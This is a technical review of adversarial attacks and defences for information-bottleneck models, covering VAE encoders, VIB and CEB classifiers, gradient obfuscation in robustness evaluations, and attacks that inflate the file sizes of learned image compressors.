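| SE trained at 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 4 |
| SE trained at 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 4 |
| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 1.5 |
| AVAE-SS | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 1.5 |

The second row matters most for anyone who wants a limit that holds outside training. Doubling the size of the attack cut this smooth encoder's accuracy from 89.6% to 1.8%, so its protection ended roughly at the radius its training examples covered. Even inside that radius, training penalises only the neighbours that its search finds, and that search was weaker than the attack used in the evaluation. AVAE loses accuracy more gradually because it was never fitted to a particular radius, but it covers only the kind of image the decoder can generate near the training data. The paper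 states that the approach provides no formal guarantees. On CelebA, AVAE did better than the smooth encoder on eyeglasses, at 68.9%, but reached only 3.6% on smiling.

On colour MNIST, AVAE also generated lower-quality images than the VAE. Its FID, which measures the difference between generated and real images, was 15.46, compared with 12.44 for the VAE (lower is better).

The quality figures in both papers are in some doubt. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, measured a reconstruction error of 261 for their own VAE on colour MNIST, compared with values near 1,370 in the earlier work. They suspected a mistake and contacted the earlier authors, who were working with them on it. For SE and AVAE, they copied the published robustness figures instead of retraining the encoders, so their paper does not independently check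 the remedies. It does support the diagnosis, since their own VAE kept only 4% of digits at radius 0.1 and 2% at radius 0.2.

### Does a larger β help?

Raising β is a much simpler remedy than inventing new training images, and researchers disagree about whether it works.

The case in favour comes from Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*. They call a VAE r-robust to a change in its input if the reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the original one. The margin of an image is the size of change up to which this holds in every direction. For small changes they prove that

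```
margin  ≥  σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖
```

σ_min is the smallest noise spread in any coordinate of z, and ‖J‖ is the overall size of the derivatives of the encoder's mean. With no attack, the encoder's own noise leaves the reconstruction within r with probability p. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so p = 0.84 gives about 1 and p = 0.5 gives 0.

With σ_min = 0.1, ‖J‖ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the margin is at least about 0.2. Doubling the noise and halving the derivatives would raise this to 0.8 if p stayed the same. Camuto and colleagues argue that a larger β increases the noise and shrinks the derivatives. The best encoder for a given β has p(z|x) proportional to r(z)·q(x|z)^(1/β), which spreads out towards the reference distribution as β grows. An approximation of the β-VAE loss also penalizes the encoder's derivatives in proportion to β. When they trained VAEs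 on MNIST with a range of β values, larger values led to more noise, smaller derivatives and wider margins across the dataset.

The researchers acknowledge that the result has limits. It relies on a linear approximation of the encoder around each image. Too large a β also ruins the reconstructions, at which point p falls to 0.5 or below and the margin disappears. In the extreme case, an encoder that always outputs the reference distribution is unaffected by attacks but carries no information about its input.

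Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) give the main evidence on the other side in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained VAEs on FashionMNIST with β from 0.5 to 10, and the average rate on test images fell from 22.5 nats to 3.9 as β rose. They then altered pictures so that each one's representation would match that of a different target picture. At higher β, the attack moved the representation less, but the altered picture's reconstruction still resembled the target more than it resembled the original, even though the altered picture itself still looked like the original.

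These findings are compatible. A larger β probably pushes the representations of all pictures closer together, relative to the noise, so an attacker has less distance to cover to reach the target. An attacker could still decide what the remaining bits would be even though the average rate fell by more than 80%, which is the more worrying result for safety boundaries.

The 2022 paper from the same group covered more datasets. It trained β-VAEs with β of 2, 5 and 10 and reported the most robust one, a choice that favours the β-VAE. The table shows results under attacks of radius 0.2. Similarity compares the reconstructions of the original and attacked images, and a score of 1 means they are identical. Accuracy is the share of classifications that the attack did not change. For colour MNIST, the task is to identify the digit.

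| Dataset | Similarity, VAE | Similarity, β-VAE | Accuracy, VAE | Accuracy, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.36 | 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1% | 0% |
| Colour MNIST | 0.19 | 0.50 | 2% | 5% |

On MNIST the β-VAE's reconstructions changed less, which agrees with Camuto and colleagues, but on FashionMNIST they changed more. Accuracy under attack stayed close to zero everywhere, and the reconstruction error on ordinary images rose by between 25% and 42%. So a larger β seems to help on some datasets and by some measures, but the gain is small and unreliable as a defence.

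The zero-weight argument suggests that training leaves the encoder free on unseen inputs because they contribute nothing to the loss, and multiplying the rate by β does not change that. Cemgil and colleagues make a similar point in their appendix, where they derive the β-VAE as a special case of their own method. For a whole number β, the β-VAE is equivalent to their method with a search that returns the training image β − 1 times, so no new input enters the loss. Any benefit on unseen inputs has to come through the shared weights.

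*Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off in image generators, where a stronger rate penalty can make the representation less sensitive to sampling errors but blurs the reconstructions. It proposes an encoder whose noise adapts to how sensitive the decoder is in each region. No adversary chooses these sampling errors, so robustness to them would be little evidence of robustness to attacks on the input.

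Khan and Storkey also found that their robustness scores, computed from the matrix G, improve with β while reconstructions get worse. Their alternative is mixup, which blends pairs of training images. The encoder learns to place each blend between the representations of its two sources, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the blend from there. This fills some of the empty regions and improved the scores with less damage to the reconstructions. But the blends all lie on straight lines between real images, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't.

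### Repairing the representation afterwards

Another option is to leave training unchanged and correct z when the model is used. Kuzina and colleagues start from the encoder's output and run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random search that moves z towards values from which the decoder could plausibly have generated the image. This in effect uses the smoother decoder to correct the output of the erratic encoder. On colour MNIST at radius 0.2, the similarity of the reconstructions rose from 0.19 to 0.90.

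Classification accuracy under attack improved much less, from 2% to 11%, and accuracy on unattacked digits fell from 100% to 42%. The classifier had been fitted to the encoder's original outputs, which may explain part of the loss. The supporting theorem applies only as the size of the attack goes to zero. The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the correction and found the attack much harder to construct, but they left more sophisticated adaptive attacks to future work.

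### Adversarial training of existing encoders

Recent methods often start with a trained encoder and train a copy of it to ignore perturbations. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies one such method, FARE, to world models, which predict how an environment will change. FARE freezes the original encoder and fine-tunes the copy so that every perturbed image in a chosen set around a clean image gets the representation that the original encoder gave the clean image. The paper argues that fine-tuning on task data can better align the encoder with the information the task needs. The training constrains the copy only within the chosen set, because inputs outside it have zero weight in the new loss, as they did in the old one.

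*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) uses the same idea to attack image protection. People can protect a picture from AI editing by adding a faint perturbation that disrupts the editor's encoder. The paper removes this protection by training a replacement encoder to give noisy images the representations of their clean originals. The training noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly matching typical protective changes of 16/255 (about 0.06) per pixel. The paper calls this noise level "a design choice rather than a guarantee".

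It also considers protections that fail when someone swaps in another encoder from the same family, and treats such a failure as a sign that the perturbation depends on one particular encoder. The zero-weight argument would lead us to expect this. Two encoders that agree on ordinary photographs can still disagree on a perturbed one, because training constrains them only on the ordinary ones.

Adding neighbours to the training set cannot come close to covering every input. For a 784-pixel image, the pictures within 0.1 of it at every pixel fill at most 0.2^784 of the space of possible pictures. The neighbourhoods of all 60,000 MNIST training images together fill less than one part in 10^543 of that space. Nearly everything outside them is static that no camera would record, but an attacker who can send pixel values directly can still submit it.

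## Do bottlenecks stop adversarial inputs to classifiers?

"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck", which introduced VIB, also claimed that bottlenecks make classifiers harder to fool. The intuition was that the encoder's noise should mask small changes to an image. The zero-weight argument gives a reason to doubt this, because adversarial inputs are missing from the training set. But the encoder uses the same weights for every input, so the intuition could still be correct in practice, and only experiments can settle that. In early experiments, bottlenecks appeared to make classifiers much harder to fool, but stronger attacks later removed most of the effect.

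### The first tests

Alemi and colleagues attacked their MNIST classifiers in two ways. The one-step fast gradient sign method (FGS) calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the classifier's loss, then moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in that direction. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack runs an optimiser on the pixels to find the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer.

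The optimisation attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0% on the first 1,000 test digits, while VIB classifiers were much more accurate over a fairly broad range of β. Attacks meant to turn zeros into ones often reached the step limit against VIB before succeeding, and those that succeeded needed larger changes.

The same researchers also tested their VIB classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It labelled 80.12% of pictures correctly while passing about 45 bits per picture. They then altered 30 pictures to get them labelled "soccer ball". This worked on all 30 against an ordinary classifier but on only 17 against VIB, where the average change to the picture was nearly seven times as large. VIB also mislabelled the other 13, so the bottleneck made it harder to force a chosen label but did not prevent errors on any of the attacked pictures.

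Two details in the paper count against noise as the explanation. On MNIST, VIB classifiers partly resisted the optimisation attack even as β approached zero, where the information penalty disappears. The paper attributes this to the mathematical form of the classifier. Switching off the encoder's noise at test time also made no noticeable difference, so the attacks can't have failed because noise masked the changes to the input.

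### The conditional entropy bottleneck

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed that classifiers are vulnerable partly because they retain too much information about their training data. VIB compares every representation with the same reference distribution, so it penalises even the bits that identify the label. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) gives each label y its own reference distribution, r(z|y), and penalises only what the representation carries beyond the label, I(X;Z|Y). It minimises

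```
average over training examples of
   [ −log q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) · KL( p(z|x) || r(z|y) ) ]
```

A lower ρ means a stronger penalty. In the simplest version, the encoder computes a mean f(x) and adds noise of variance 1, and r(z|y) is a bell curve of the same width around a learned centre μ_y. The divergence is then ½‖f(x) − μ_y‖² nats, so training pulls all pictures with the same label towards one point. Fischer argued that this method approximates the information bottleneck objective more tightly than VIB. According to *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (2025), later work confirmed this only under certain conditions.

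On FashionMNIST, Fischer found that a lower estimate of the mutual information settled at 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) when ρ was 0, just enough to identify one of ten classes. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled this classifier 35.8% of the time, compared with 100% for an ordinary one.

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) reports a bolder result. They attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 20 steps of PGD that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. An ordinary network was 8% accurate under PGD. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained a network, using PGD attacks as its training examples, and its reported accuracy under PGD is 45.8%. Many CEB networks beat both without seeing an adversarial input in training. The CEB networks also labelled 93.9% to 95.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, against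 87.3% for the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, CEB raised the accuracy of a 152-layer network under a targeted attack from 0.09% to 17.09%.

If this had held up, CEB would have been a remarkable defence, since adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. But some of the paper's results are odd. Under an attack that limited the Euclidean size of the change instead of the change per pixel, the ordinary network kept 66% accuracy and the adversarially trained one only 45.7%. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training generalises poorly to unfamiliar attacks. The attack may instead have been too weak to expose the weakness of an undefended network.

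The robustness also depended on removing batch normalisation, a routine rescaling step between layers. With that step left in, CEB networks of the same design rarely kept more than 10% accuracy under the per-pixel attack. It's hard to see why that would matter if the robustness came from limiting information.

Finally, the researchers turned off the noise at test time and passed on f(x) itself. The information bound depends on the noise, so it did not apply to the networks under attack. Any robustness those networks had came from how training had shaped f(x).

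The evidence on natural shift is easier to trust because the test uses fixed corruptions, so a weak search for adversarial inputs cannot inflate the result. On a benchmark that applies corruptions such as blur and snow to CIFAR-10 pictures, lowering ρ from 5 to 0 cut the relative error score from 61.2 to 52.0. The augmented training pictures included changes in brightness and contrast, which are among the test corruptions, but this was true of both networks.

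### The grey picture and the restarts

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests with stronger attacks. Alemi, the lead inventor of VIB, was a co-author.

They first tested VIB on MNIST against one-step FGS and again found large gains over an ordinary network. But the gains persisted at ε = 0.5, which should be impossible. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. Some VIB classifiers scored above 10%, so FGS was weaker than this attack, which requires no knowledge of the network.

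Next they ran PGD for 40 steps with changes of up to 0.2 and restarted it from many random points near each digit. As the number of restarts grew, VIB's accuracy fell to zero. When changes were limited to 0.1, enough restarts made VIB less robust than the ordinary network.

Restarts matter because a digit counts as correctly classified only if every attempt fails. If each attempt on a digit has a 5% chance of success, the digit is still correctly classified 95% of the time after one attempt, but only 0.6% of the time after 100 independent attempts. A single run of PGD would therefore make that classifier look much more robust than it is.

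On CIFAR-10, some of the ordinary networks scored above 45.8% under a single run of PGD. These networks had no defence, so the score was a clear sign that the attack was too weak. Korshunova and colleagues then used a stronger combination of attacks. It included two versions of PGD from AutoAttack, a standard suite, that adjust their step sizes automatically. Each ran for 100 steps with five restarts. The combination also included MultiTargeted, which ran for 200 steps with ten restarts.

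Every ordinary network fell to 0% accuracy. The best CEB network kept 15.8%, but results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting values. The researchers could not identify the cause, but suggested that bottleneck models may be difficult to train and that an imperfect attack might still explain part of the variation. They called their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks improve on an undefended network, which seems fair because 15.8% is well above zero but they could not produce it reliably.

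### How a defence can hide from an attack

The usual name for this problem is gradient obfuscation. The network still has adversarial inputs close to ordinary ones, but attacks that follow the gradient are bad at finding them. Plots of the best CEB network's loss around test images showed large flat areas, where the gradient is little help to an attack. High confidence alone can make the loss this flat. If the correct label's score is 30 units above every other score, the cross-entropy loss is around 10^−13, and its gradient is about as small. An attack that uses the difference between the scores avoids this problem, which is one reason to try several losses.

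Noise obfuscates gradients in another way, by making each one depend on a random draw. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EoT), averages the gradient over many draws before each attack step.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, list five warning signs that Anish Athalye and colleagues had identified:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
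- Attacks without access to the network's internals do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on size sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

The grey square is a version of the third test. Fischer had relied on something like the second, arguing that since adversarial inputs built on other networks did less damage than direct attacks, CEB does not hide its gradients. But a defence can pass all five tests and still depend on hiding its gradients. Popovic and colleagues showed this with a defence that adds learned amounts of noise inside a network. In one comparison, on 100 ImageNet classes, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws, accuracy was 44.5%, worse than without the noise. This defence has no information penalty,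 so the result doesn't transfer directly to bottlenecks, but it does cast doubt on testing a noisy encoder with an ordinary attack and a checklist.

### A toy problem with one fragile feature

Korshunova and colleagues also built a problem simple enough that the right answer is certain. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature x₁ is a random number between 0 and 10 when the label is 1, and between −10 and 0 when it is −1, so its sign always gives the label. Feature x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time.

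An ideal bottleneck would pass on only the sign of x₁, which takes 1 bit and determines the label. Passing on the sign of x₂ would also take 1 bit but give only 0.53 bits about the label. The sign of x₁ is also more robust. An attacker who can change a feature by 1 can always reverse the sign of x₂, but can reverse the sign of x₁ only when x₁ is within 1 of zero, which is true of 10% of inputs.

The trained VIB classifier used both features, and adding 1 to x₂ or subtracting 1 from it, depending on the label, fooled the classifier. The researchers suggested several possible causes, including the training algorithm, the approximate objective and the competition between its two terms, but did not determine which was responsible. In a different toy problem, with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, VIB was more robust than a linear classifier, but only when the noise was left on at test time.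 Compression therefore sometimes favours the robust feature, but even in two dimensions the trained encoder may not be the one the theory describes.

### A wrong label fits the budget

A more basic problem, which better training would not fix, is that a wrong label takes no more bits than the right one. The burglar in a courier's uniform fooled the door camera for the same reason. An encoder that can output only ten symbols, one for each class, has a hard cap of 3.3 bits, but it can still output "truck" for a picture of a frog.

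Tightening the information limit doesn't help either, because any limit low enough to exclude wrong answers also excludes right ones. Alemi and colleagues found that VIB's error on ordinary digits rose sharply once the mutual information fell below 3.3 bits, because the encoder could no longer tell ten classes apart.

Mutual information can stay the same while accuracy falls to zero. If an attack makes every zero register as a one, every one as a two, and so on, with every nine registering as a zero, the representation still identifies the original digit perfectly. It carries 3.3 bits when the digits are equally common, yet the attacker has made every label wrong without the representation carrying any excess information.

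Accuracy under attack is therefore poor evidence about whether the information limit holds, because a classifier can fail completely without any extra bits getting through, or stay accurate while extra bits get through that the decoder ignores. Fischer came closest to measuring the bits, by using the rate to detect attacked pictures. For the CEB classifier with ρ = 0, the rate separated Carlini–Wagner attacks from ordinary pictures almost perfectly, so those attacks did make the representation unusual. But the attack ran at its default settings, which do not constrain the rate. An adaptive attack would include the rate in its objective, to find pictures that are misclassified but have an ordinary rate.

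### Information that survives an attack

One can put the worst case into the information term itself. Let an attacker change each input by at most ε, and write X′ for the altered inputs and Z′ for their representations. The worst-case mutual information is the smallest value the attacker can force,

```
I_worst = min over permitted X′ of  I(X′;Z′)
```

and the drop from I(X;Z) to I_worst is the representation vulnerability. A large drop guarantees errors. With K equally likely labels, Fano's inequality gives

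```
share of wrong labels under attack  ≥  1 − (I_worst + 1) / log2(K)
```

The proof uses the fact that Z′ can't carry more information about the label than about X′. With ten classes, an attack that reduces the information to 1 bit causes an error rate of at least 40%, whatever decoder follows. The grey square reduces the information to zero. The bound then guarantees an error rate of at least 70%, although the true rate is 90%.

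A robust classifier needs a high I_worst, but a high I_worst doesn't guarantee robustness, as the shifted digits show. Maximising I_worst raises the minimum amount of information that gets through the encoder under attack, whereas a bottleneck meant to block secrets has to limit the maximum. Training for a high minimum could make that limit harder to achieve.

### Later bottleneck defences

In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) cite the re-evaluation as a motive for CausalIB, a variant meant to repair the method. CausalIB adds several draws of noise to the features and penalises differences in how the output responds to each draw. They aim to separate an image's content from its style, which they regard as the fragile part.

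Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CausalIB kept 28.7% accuracy and plain VIB 18.6%, while the undefended network fell to 0%. These results are encouraging only if they don't come from noise that made the attack less effective, and that is uncertain. The paper reports four checks for gradient obfuscation, all similar to the warning signs above. Its "adaptive" test is the Carlini–Wagner attack with 20 steps, and the description doesn't mention averaging over the noise. This test was weaker than AutoAttack, since CausalIB kept 35.4% accuracy under it.

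The paper's own results are another reason for caution. VIB's accuracy fell to 39.4% under one-step attacks without access to the network but only to 41.9% under those with full access, which is one of the five warning signs. CausalIB's accuracy under 20-step PGD was almost the same for both kinds of attack (36.0% and 35.9%), though full access should normally help an attacker much more than that.

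Another approach, adversarial training, replaces the loss on each training picture with the largest loss an attack can find by slightly changing the picture. A designer can also add an information penalty. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared several such combinations. One of them, HBaR, replaces mutual information with another measure of statistical dependence. Without adversarial training, both CEB and HBaR scored 0% under AutoAttack.

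Their own method, IBD, trains a student network to match the features and predictions of an adversarially trained teacher. The student kept 25.49% without training on adversarial inputs, but its teacher had trained on them, so this isn't evidence that compression alone provides robustness. IBD's penalty limits only the information about the image that the student's features carry beyond the teacher's, I(X;Z|T). If the teacher's features carry a lot of information about the image, the student's may too.

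The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The first row uses AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted, and the other rows use AutoAttack alone. Comparisons are most reliable within one paper because the networks differ between papers.

| Method | Adversarial inputs in training | Source | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEB, best network | No | Korshunova and colleagues | 15.8% |
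| CEB | No | Kuang and colleagues | 0% |
| VIB | No | Hua and colleagues | 18.6% |
| CausalIB | No | Hua and colleagues | 28.7% |
| IBD | Teacher only | Kuang and colleagues | 25.5% |
| Adversarial training, no bottleneck | Yes | Kuang and colleagues | 47.7% |
| CEB with adversarial training | Yes | Kuang and colleagues | 48.9% |
| IBD with adversarial training | Yes | Kuang and colleagues | 52.1% |

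Adversarial training accounts for nearly all the robustness in the last three rows, and CEB adds about one percentage point. These rows use the best network saved during training. CEB's advantage is larger at the end of training, 45.9% against 41.6% for adversarial training alone, perhaps because CEB reduces overfitting to the training attacks. TRADES, an improved form of adversarial training with no bottleneck, is more robust than CEB in both comparisons, with 49.6% for the best network and 47.0% at the end of training.

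IBD's advantage comes mostly from the teacher's predictions. Accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.4% when Kuang and colleagues replaced those predictions with ordinary labels, but only to 51.5% when they removed the feature-matching term, which serves as the information penalty.

AutoAttack is a strong general test, but it wasn't designed for bottlenecks, and none of the evaluations in the table reports an attack that targets the bottleneck itself. For CEB, a natural adaptive attack would move f(x) towards the centre μ_y of a wrong class instead of trying to increase the classifier's loss. The squared distance to that centre keeps changing even where the classifier's loss is flat, so it would still give the attack a useful gradient.

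## Can an input make a learned compressor send more bits?

Learned image compression allows a direct test of how many bits a bottleneck passes, because the compressor writes its representation to a file whose size anyone can measure. Accuracy under attack is a poor measure of this. Researchers have made compressed files up to 56 times larger by changing pictures in ways that are hard to see.

### From picture to file

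JPEG and other conventional formats follow rules that engineers wrote. A learned compressor uses trained networks for most of the same work:

1. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of numbers.
2. Rounding turns these into whole numbers, which form the representation z.
3. An entropy model assigns a probability r(z) to every possible representation.
4. An arithmetic coder uses those probabilities to write z as a string of bits, with shorter strings for likelier representations.
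5. The receiver uses the same entropy model to recover z exactly, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it.

The string takes about −log2 r(z) bits, where r(z) is the probability assigned to the representation z. Each halving of this probability adds one bit, so a representation with probability 1/1,000,000 takes about 20 bits. *Parallel Neural Local Lossless Compression* (2022) uses the same relation for lossless compressors.

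The compressor's entropy model is the reference distribution r(z). The encoder adds no noise when the compressor is in use, so p(z|x) puts all its probability on a single z. Its KL divergence from r(z) is then exactly −log2 r(z), so the file length equals the image's rate R(x).

Training minimises

```
average over training pictures of  [ −log2 r(z) + λ · distortion ]
```

where distortion is usually the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. A larger λ gives better pictures and longer files, so developers train a separate model for each of several values and offer them as quality levels. (Rounding gives no useful gradient, so training replaces it with random noise between −½ and ½.) As in VIB, the loss limits only the average length over the training pictures.

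### The MALICE attack

In *MALICE*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked six compressor designs, each at six quality levels, using the 24 photographs of the Kodak test set. The designs differ mainly in their entropy models. The simplest, "factor", uses the same learned distributions for every picture.

The other five adapt the distributions to the picture. A second, smaller encoder summarises the representation as side information, which is also stored in the file. A network uses this summary, called the hyperprior, to predict a bell curve for each number in z. The "hyper0" design predicts only the spread of each curve, while "hyperPri" also predicts the mean. "HyperCm" also uses numbers that the receiver has already decoded. "ResidOrg" and "residAtn" use the same kind of entropy model as hyperCm, with stronger encoders and decoders. ResidAtn also has attention modules, which give some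 features more weight and others less.

The main attack used full access to the compressor. It followed the gradient of the estimated file length for up to 600 steps, keeping the typical change to a pixel value within 7/255. Liu and colleagues describe these changes as imperceptible.

The largest relative increase was for hyperCm at its lowest quality, where the attack made the average file 56 times larger, from 0.111 to 6.226 bits per pixel. For a Kodak photograph, that is an increase from about 5 kilobytes to 306. HyperPri reached a higher rate, 21.7 bits per pixel at its second-highest quality, which is only about 10% below the 24 bits per pixel of an uncompressed colour image. Files from the factor design grew only 1.6 to 2.5 times.

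Random noise of the same size had much less effect. It made hyperCm's lowest-quality files 1% larger, and no design's files grew by more than 38% at any quality. Testing with noise alone would have made these compressors' file sizes look fairly stable.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who can run the compressor but cannot see inside it. This attacker created adversarial images using five substitute networks that imitate JPEG, then kept the set that most increased the size of the target's compressed files. The files grew by a factor of up to 1.9. They expect images made with substitutes more like the target to transfer better, so this figure probably understates the danger from such an attacker.

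The table shows how many times longer the files became, as a range over quality levels.

| Compressor | Attack with full access | Attack through substitutes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 1.6–2.5 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.0–1.1 |
| hyper0 | 4.0–6.6 | 1.3–1.9 | 1.0–1.4 |
| hyperPri | 3.5–32.7 | 1.3–1.9 | 1.0–1.4 |
| hyperCm | 17.1–56.3 | 1.4–1.9 | 1.0–1.4 |
| residOrg | 6.0–30.1 | 1.4–1.8 | 1.0–1.3 |
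| residAtn | 2.8–8.6 | 1.4–1.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| factorAtn | 1.8–2.6 | 1.2–1.6 | 1.0–1.1 |
| JPEG | not tested | 1.3–1.5 | not tested |

JPEG files grew by up to 53% in the substitute test, less than files from most of the learned compressors but about the same as those from factor. A hand-written format is therefore vulnerable too. However, this comparison covers only the weaker attack, and it may be slightly unfair to JPEG because the attacker's substitutes imitated JPEG.

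The researchers propose factorAtn as a more robust compressor. It adds attention modules to factor, because residAtn had held up better than residOrg. They report that it gives the best combination of compression and robustness at the four lower quality levels. The attack roughly doubled the size of factorAtn's files, and at every level they grew by a slightly larger multiple than factor's. But they were 7% to 16% smaller than factor's before the attack and still 3% to 5% smaller after it. FactorAtn is therefore a better compressor than factor, with similar robustness.

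### Why richer entropy models are more fragile

A good entropy model saves bits by making confident predictions, but it uses many bits when a confident prediction is wrong. Suppose the model predicts a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for some number in z. Encoding a 0 then takes 1.4 bits, while encoding a 10 takes about 70. A less confident prediction, with standard deviation 10, would take 4.6 bits for the 0 and only 5.4 for the 10.

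The factor design has to use the same distributions for every picture, so they tend to be broad. A hyperprior can narrow them to suit each picture, which works well as long as the side information is accurate. But the side information also comes from a trained network, and an attacker who changes the picture can change both the prediction and the number it is meant to predict.

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a more accurate entropy model gives the attack a more accurate target. This seems incomplete, because the arithmetic coder works from the entropy model, so even a simple model gives the attack a close estimate of the actual file length.

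Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, traced the source of the extra bits by attacking eight compressors and then replacing one part of the calculation at a time with its clean value, computed from the unaltered picture. The attack raised the rate of one compressor, which has the same design as hyperCm, to 13.67 bits per pixel. Restoring the clean hyperprior cut this to 0.84, even though the compressor was still encoding the attacked representation. Restoring the clean representation, with the attacked hyperprior still in place, cut it only to 13.51.

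The representation itself had become only slightly harder to compress. But the attack had made the predictions so inaccurate that even the ordinary picture's numbers would have taken many bits to send. The average gap between a number and its predicted mean was 36 under attack and 0.27 with the clean hyperprior.

Seven of the eight compressors have a hyperprior, and restoring it was the most effective repair for six of them. In the seventh, which MALICE calls hyper0 and which predicts no means, the changed representation mattered slightly more than the changed hyperprior. In some of the other compressors, restoring the hyperprior removed only about half of the attacked rate, so bad predictions are the main cause of the extra bits but not the only one.

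A related problem may arise without an attacker. *Parallel Neural Local Lossless Compression* discusses the hypothesis that models that learn long-range patterns specific to one kind of image generalise worse to other kinds. The paper therefore favours entropy models that use only nearby pixels.

### What the extra bits prove

These experiments show that a compressor with a low average rate on ordinary pictures can still have a high rate on pictures chosen by an attacker. This matters even if the bottleneck is only there for efficiency, because an attacker who sends only such pictures can multiply the bandwidth bill or fill the storage. Liu and colleagues were considering this threat.

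The results are much weaker evidence that more information about the picture got through. When the lowest-quality hyperCm files grew to 56 times their original size, the quality of the rebuilt pictures hardly changed. Their PSNR, which measures closeness to the original (higher is better), went from 28.09 to 28.14 decibels.

Wu and colleagues' replacement test supports the same conclusion. The clean representation takes 13.51 bits per pixel under the attacked hyperprior, so most of those bits can't describe anything new in z. They mostly reflect a gap between the rate and the mutual information, as with the noisy number in an earlier section. The attacked hyperprior itself took more bits, 0.28 per pixel instead of 0.006, and some of those could carry information about the altered picture. Neither study tried to extract a secret from the longer files, so we don't know whether an attacker could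 use the extra length.

The file length is still a valid upper bound on the information sent, but at 13 bits per pixel it rules out very little. A designer who wants a useful guarantee would have to limit the code length itself, which a later section covers.

### Later attacks and defences

*Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) attacked the same six designs with separate code and got a similar ranking. Factor's files grew 1.6 to 2.6 times, and hyperCm's grew up to 19 times. MALICE had made hyperCm's files 32 times longer at the same quality level. The gap may be because the two attacks limited the changes in different ways and MALICE ran more search steps. Each figure is only the largest increase that one search found.

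Zhu and colleagues also tested H.266, a modern hand-designed codec, on adversarial pictures made by attacking hyperCm with a single gradient step. H.266's files grew from 0.04 to 0.15 bits per pixel, a slightly larger relative increase than hyperCm's, which grew from 0.19 to 0.56. High-frequency noise is hard for any codec to compress, so tampering with a picture can make conventional codecs send more bits too. But the 20- to 50-fold increases appeared only in attacks with full access to a learned model.

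Wu and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker doesn't know which quality level the target will use. They searched for one altered picture that would work at six levels at once. Some of the attacks aimed partly or wholly at picture quality. For a compressor built on transformers, the average increase fell from 12.5 bits per pixel to 1.4. Keeping the quality level secret helped much less with a compressor that uses one set of weights for all levels, where the increase fell only from 7.6 to 5.2.

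Judging robustness by file size alone can also be misleading. In their results, the factor design had the smallest increase in rate of the eight compressors, 0.30 bits per pixel, but the largest increase in distortion.

Adversarial training is the best-tested defence. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the low-quality hyperCm model on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures, which reduced the growth in bits under attack from 19 times to 1.4 times but raised the rate-distortion loss on ordinary pictures by 34%. The evaluation used the same type of attack as the training, so it doesn't show how well the defence works against other types.

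When Wu and colleagues trained a transformer compressor on attacks against both rate and quality, the average increase in its bitrate under attack fell from 12.5 bits per pixel to 0.38. When they trained another compressor only on attacks against quality, its average increase fell only from 7.6 to 6.9. That training included no pictures chosen to produce long files, so this is another example of the zero-weight problem.

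Another defence uses gradient descent to adjust each picture just before encoding, to lower its bit rate and distortion without changing the compressor. Wu and colleagues measured how well this repairs the hyperprior, with the other parts of the calculation restored to their clean values. The rate fell from 13.5 bits per pixel to 0.47 for the hyperCm design, but only from 3.16 to 3.14 for a different compressor.

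*Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) continues research on corrections made at the time of use. A survey, *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), warns that these corrections can become less effective against adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows about the correction can search for pictures whose files stay long even after it is applied. The survey also notes that training-based defences may reduce compression performance on clean pictures, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' result.

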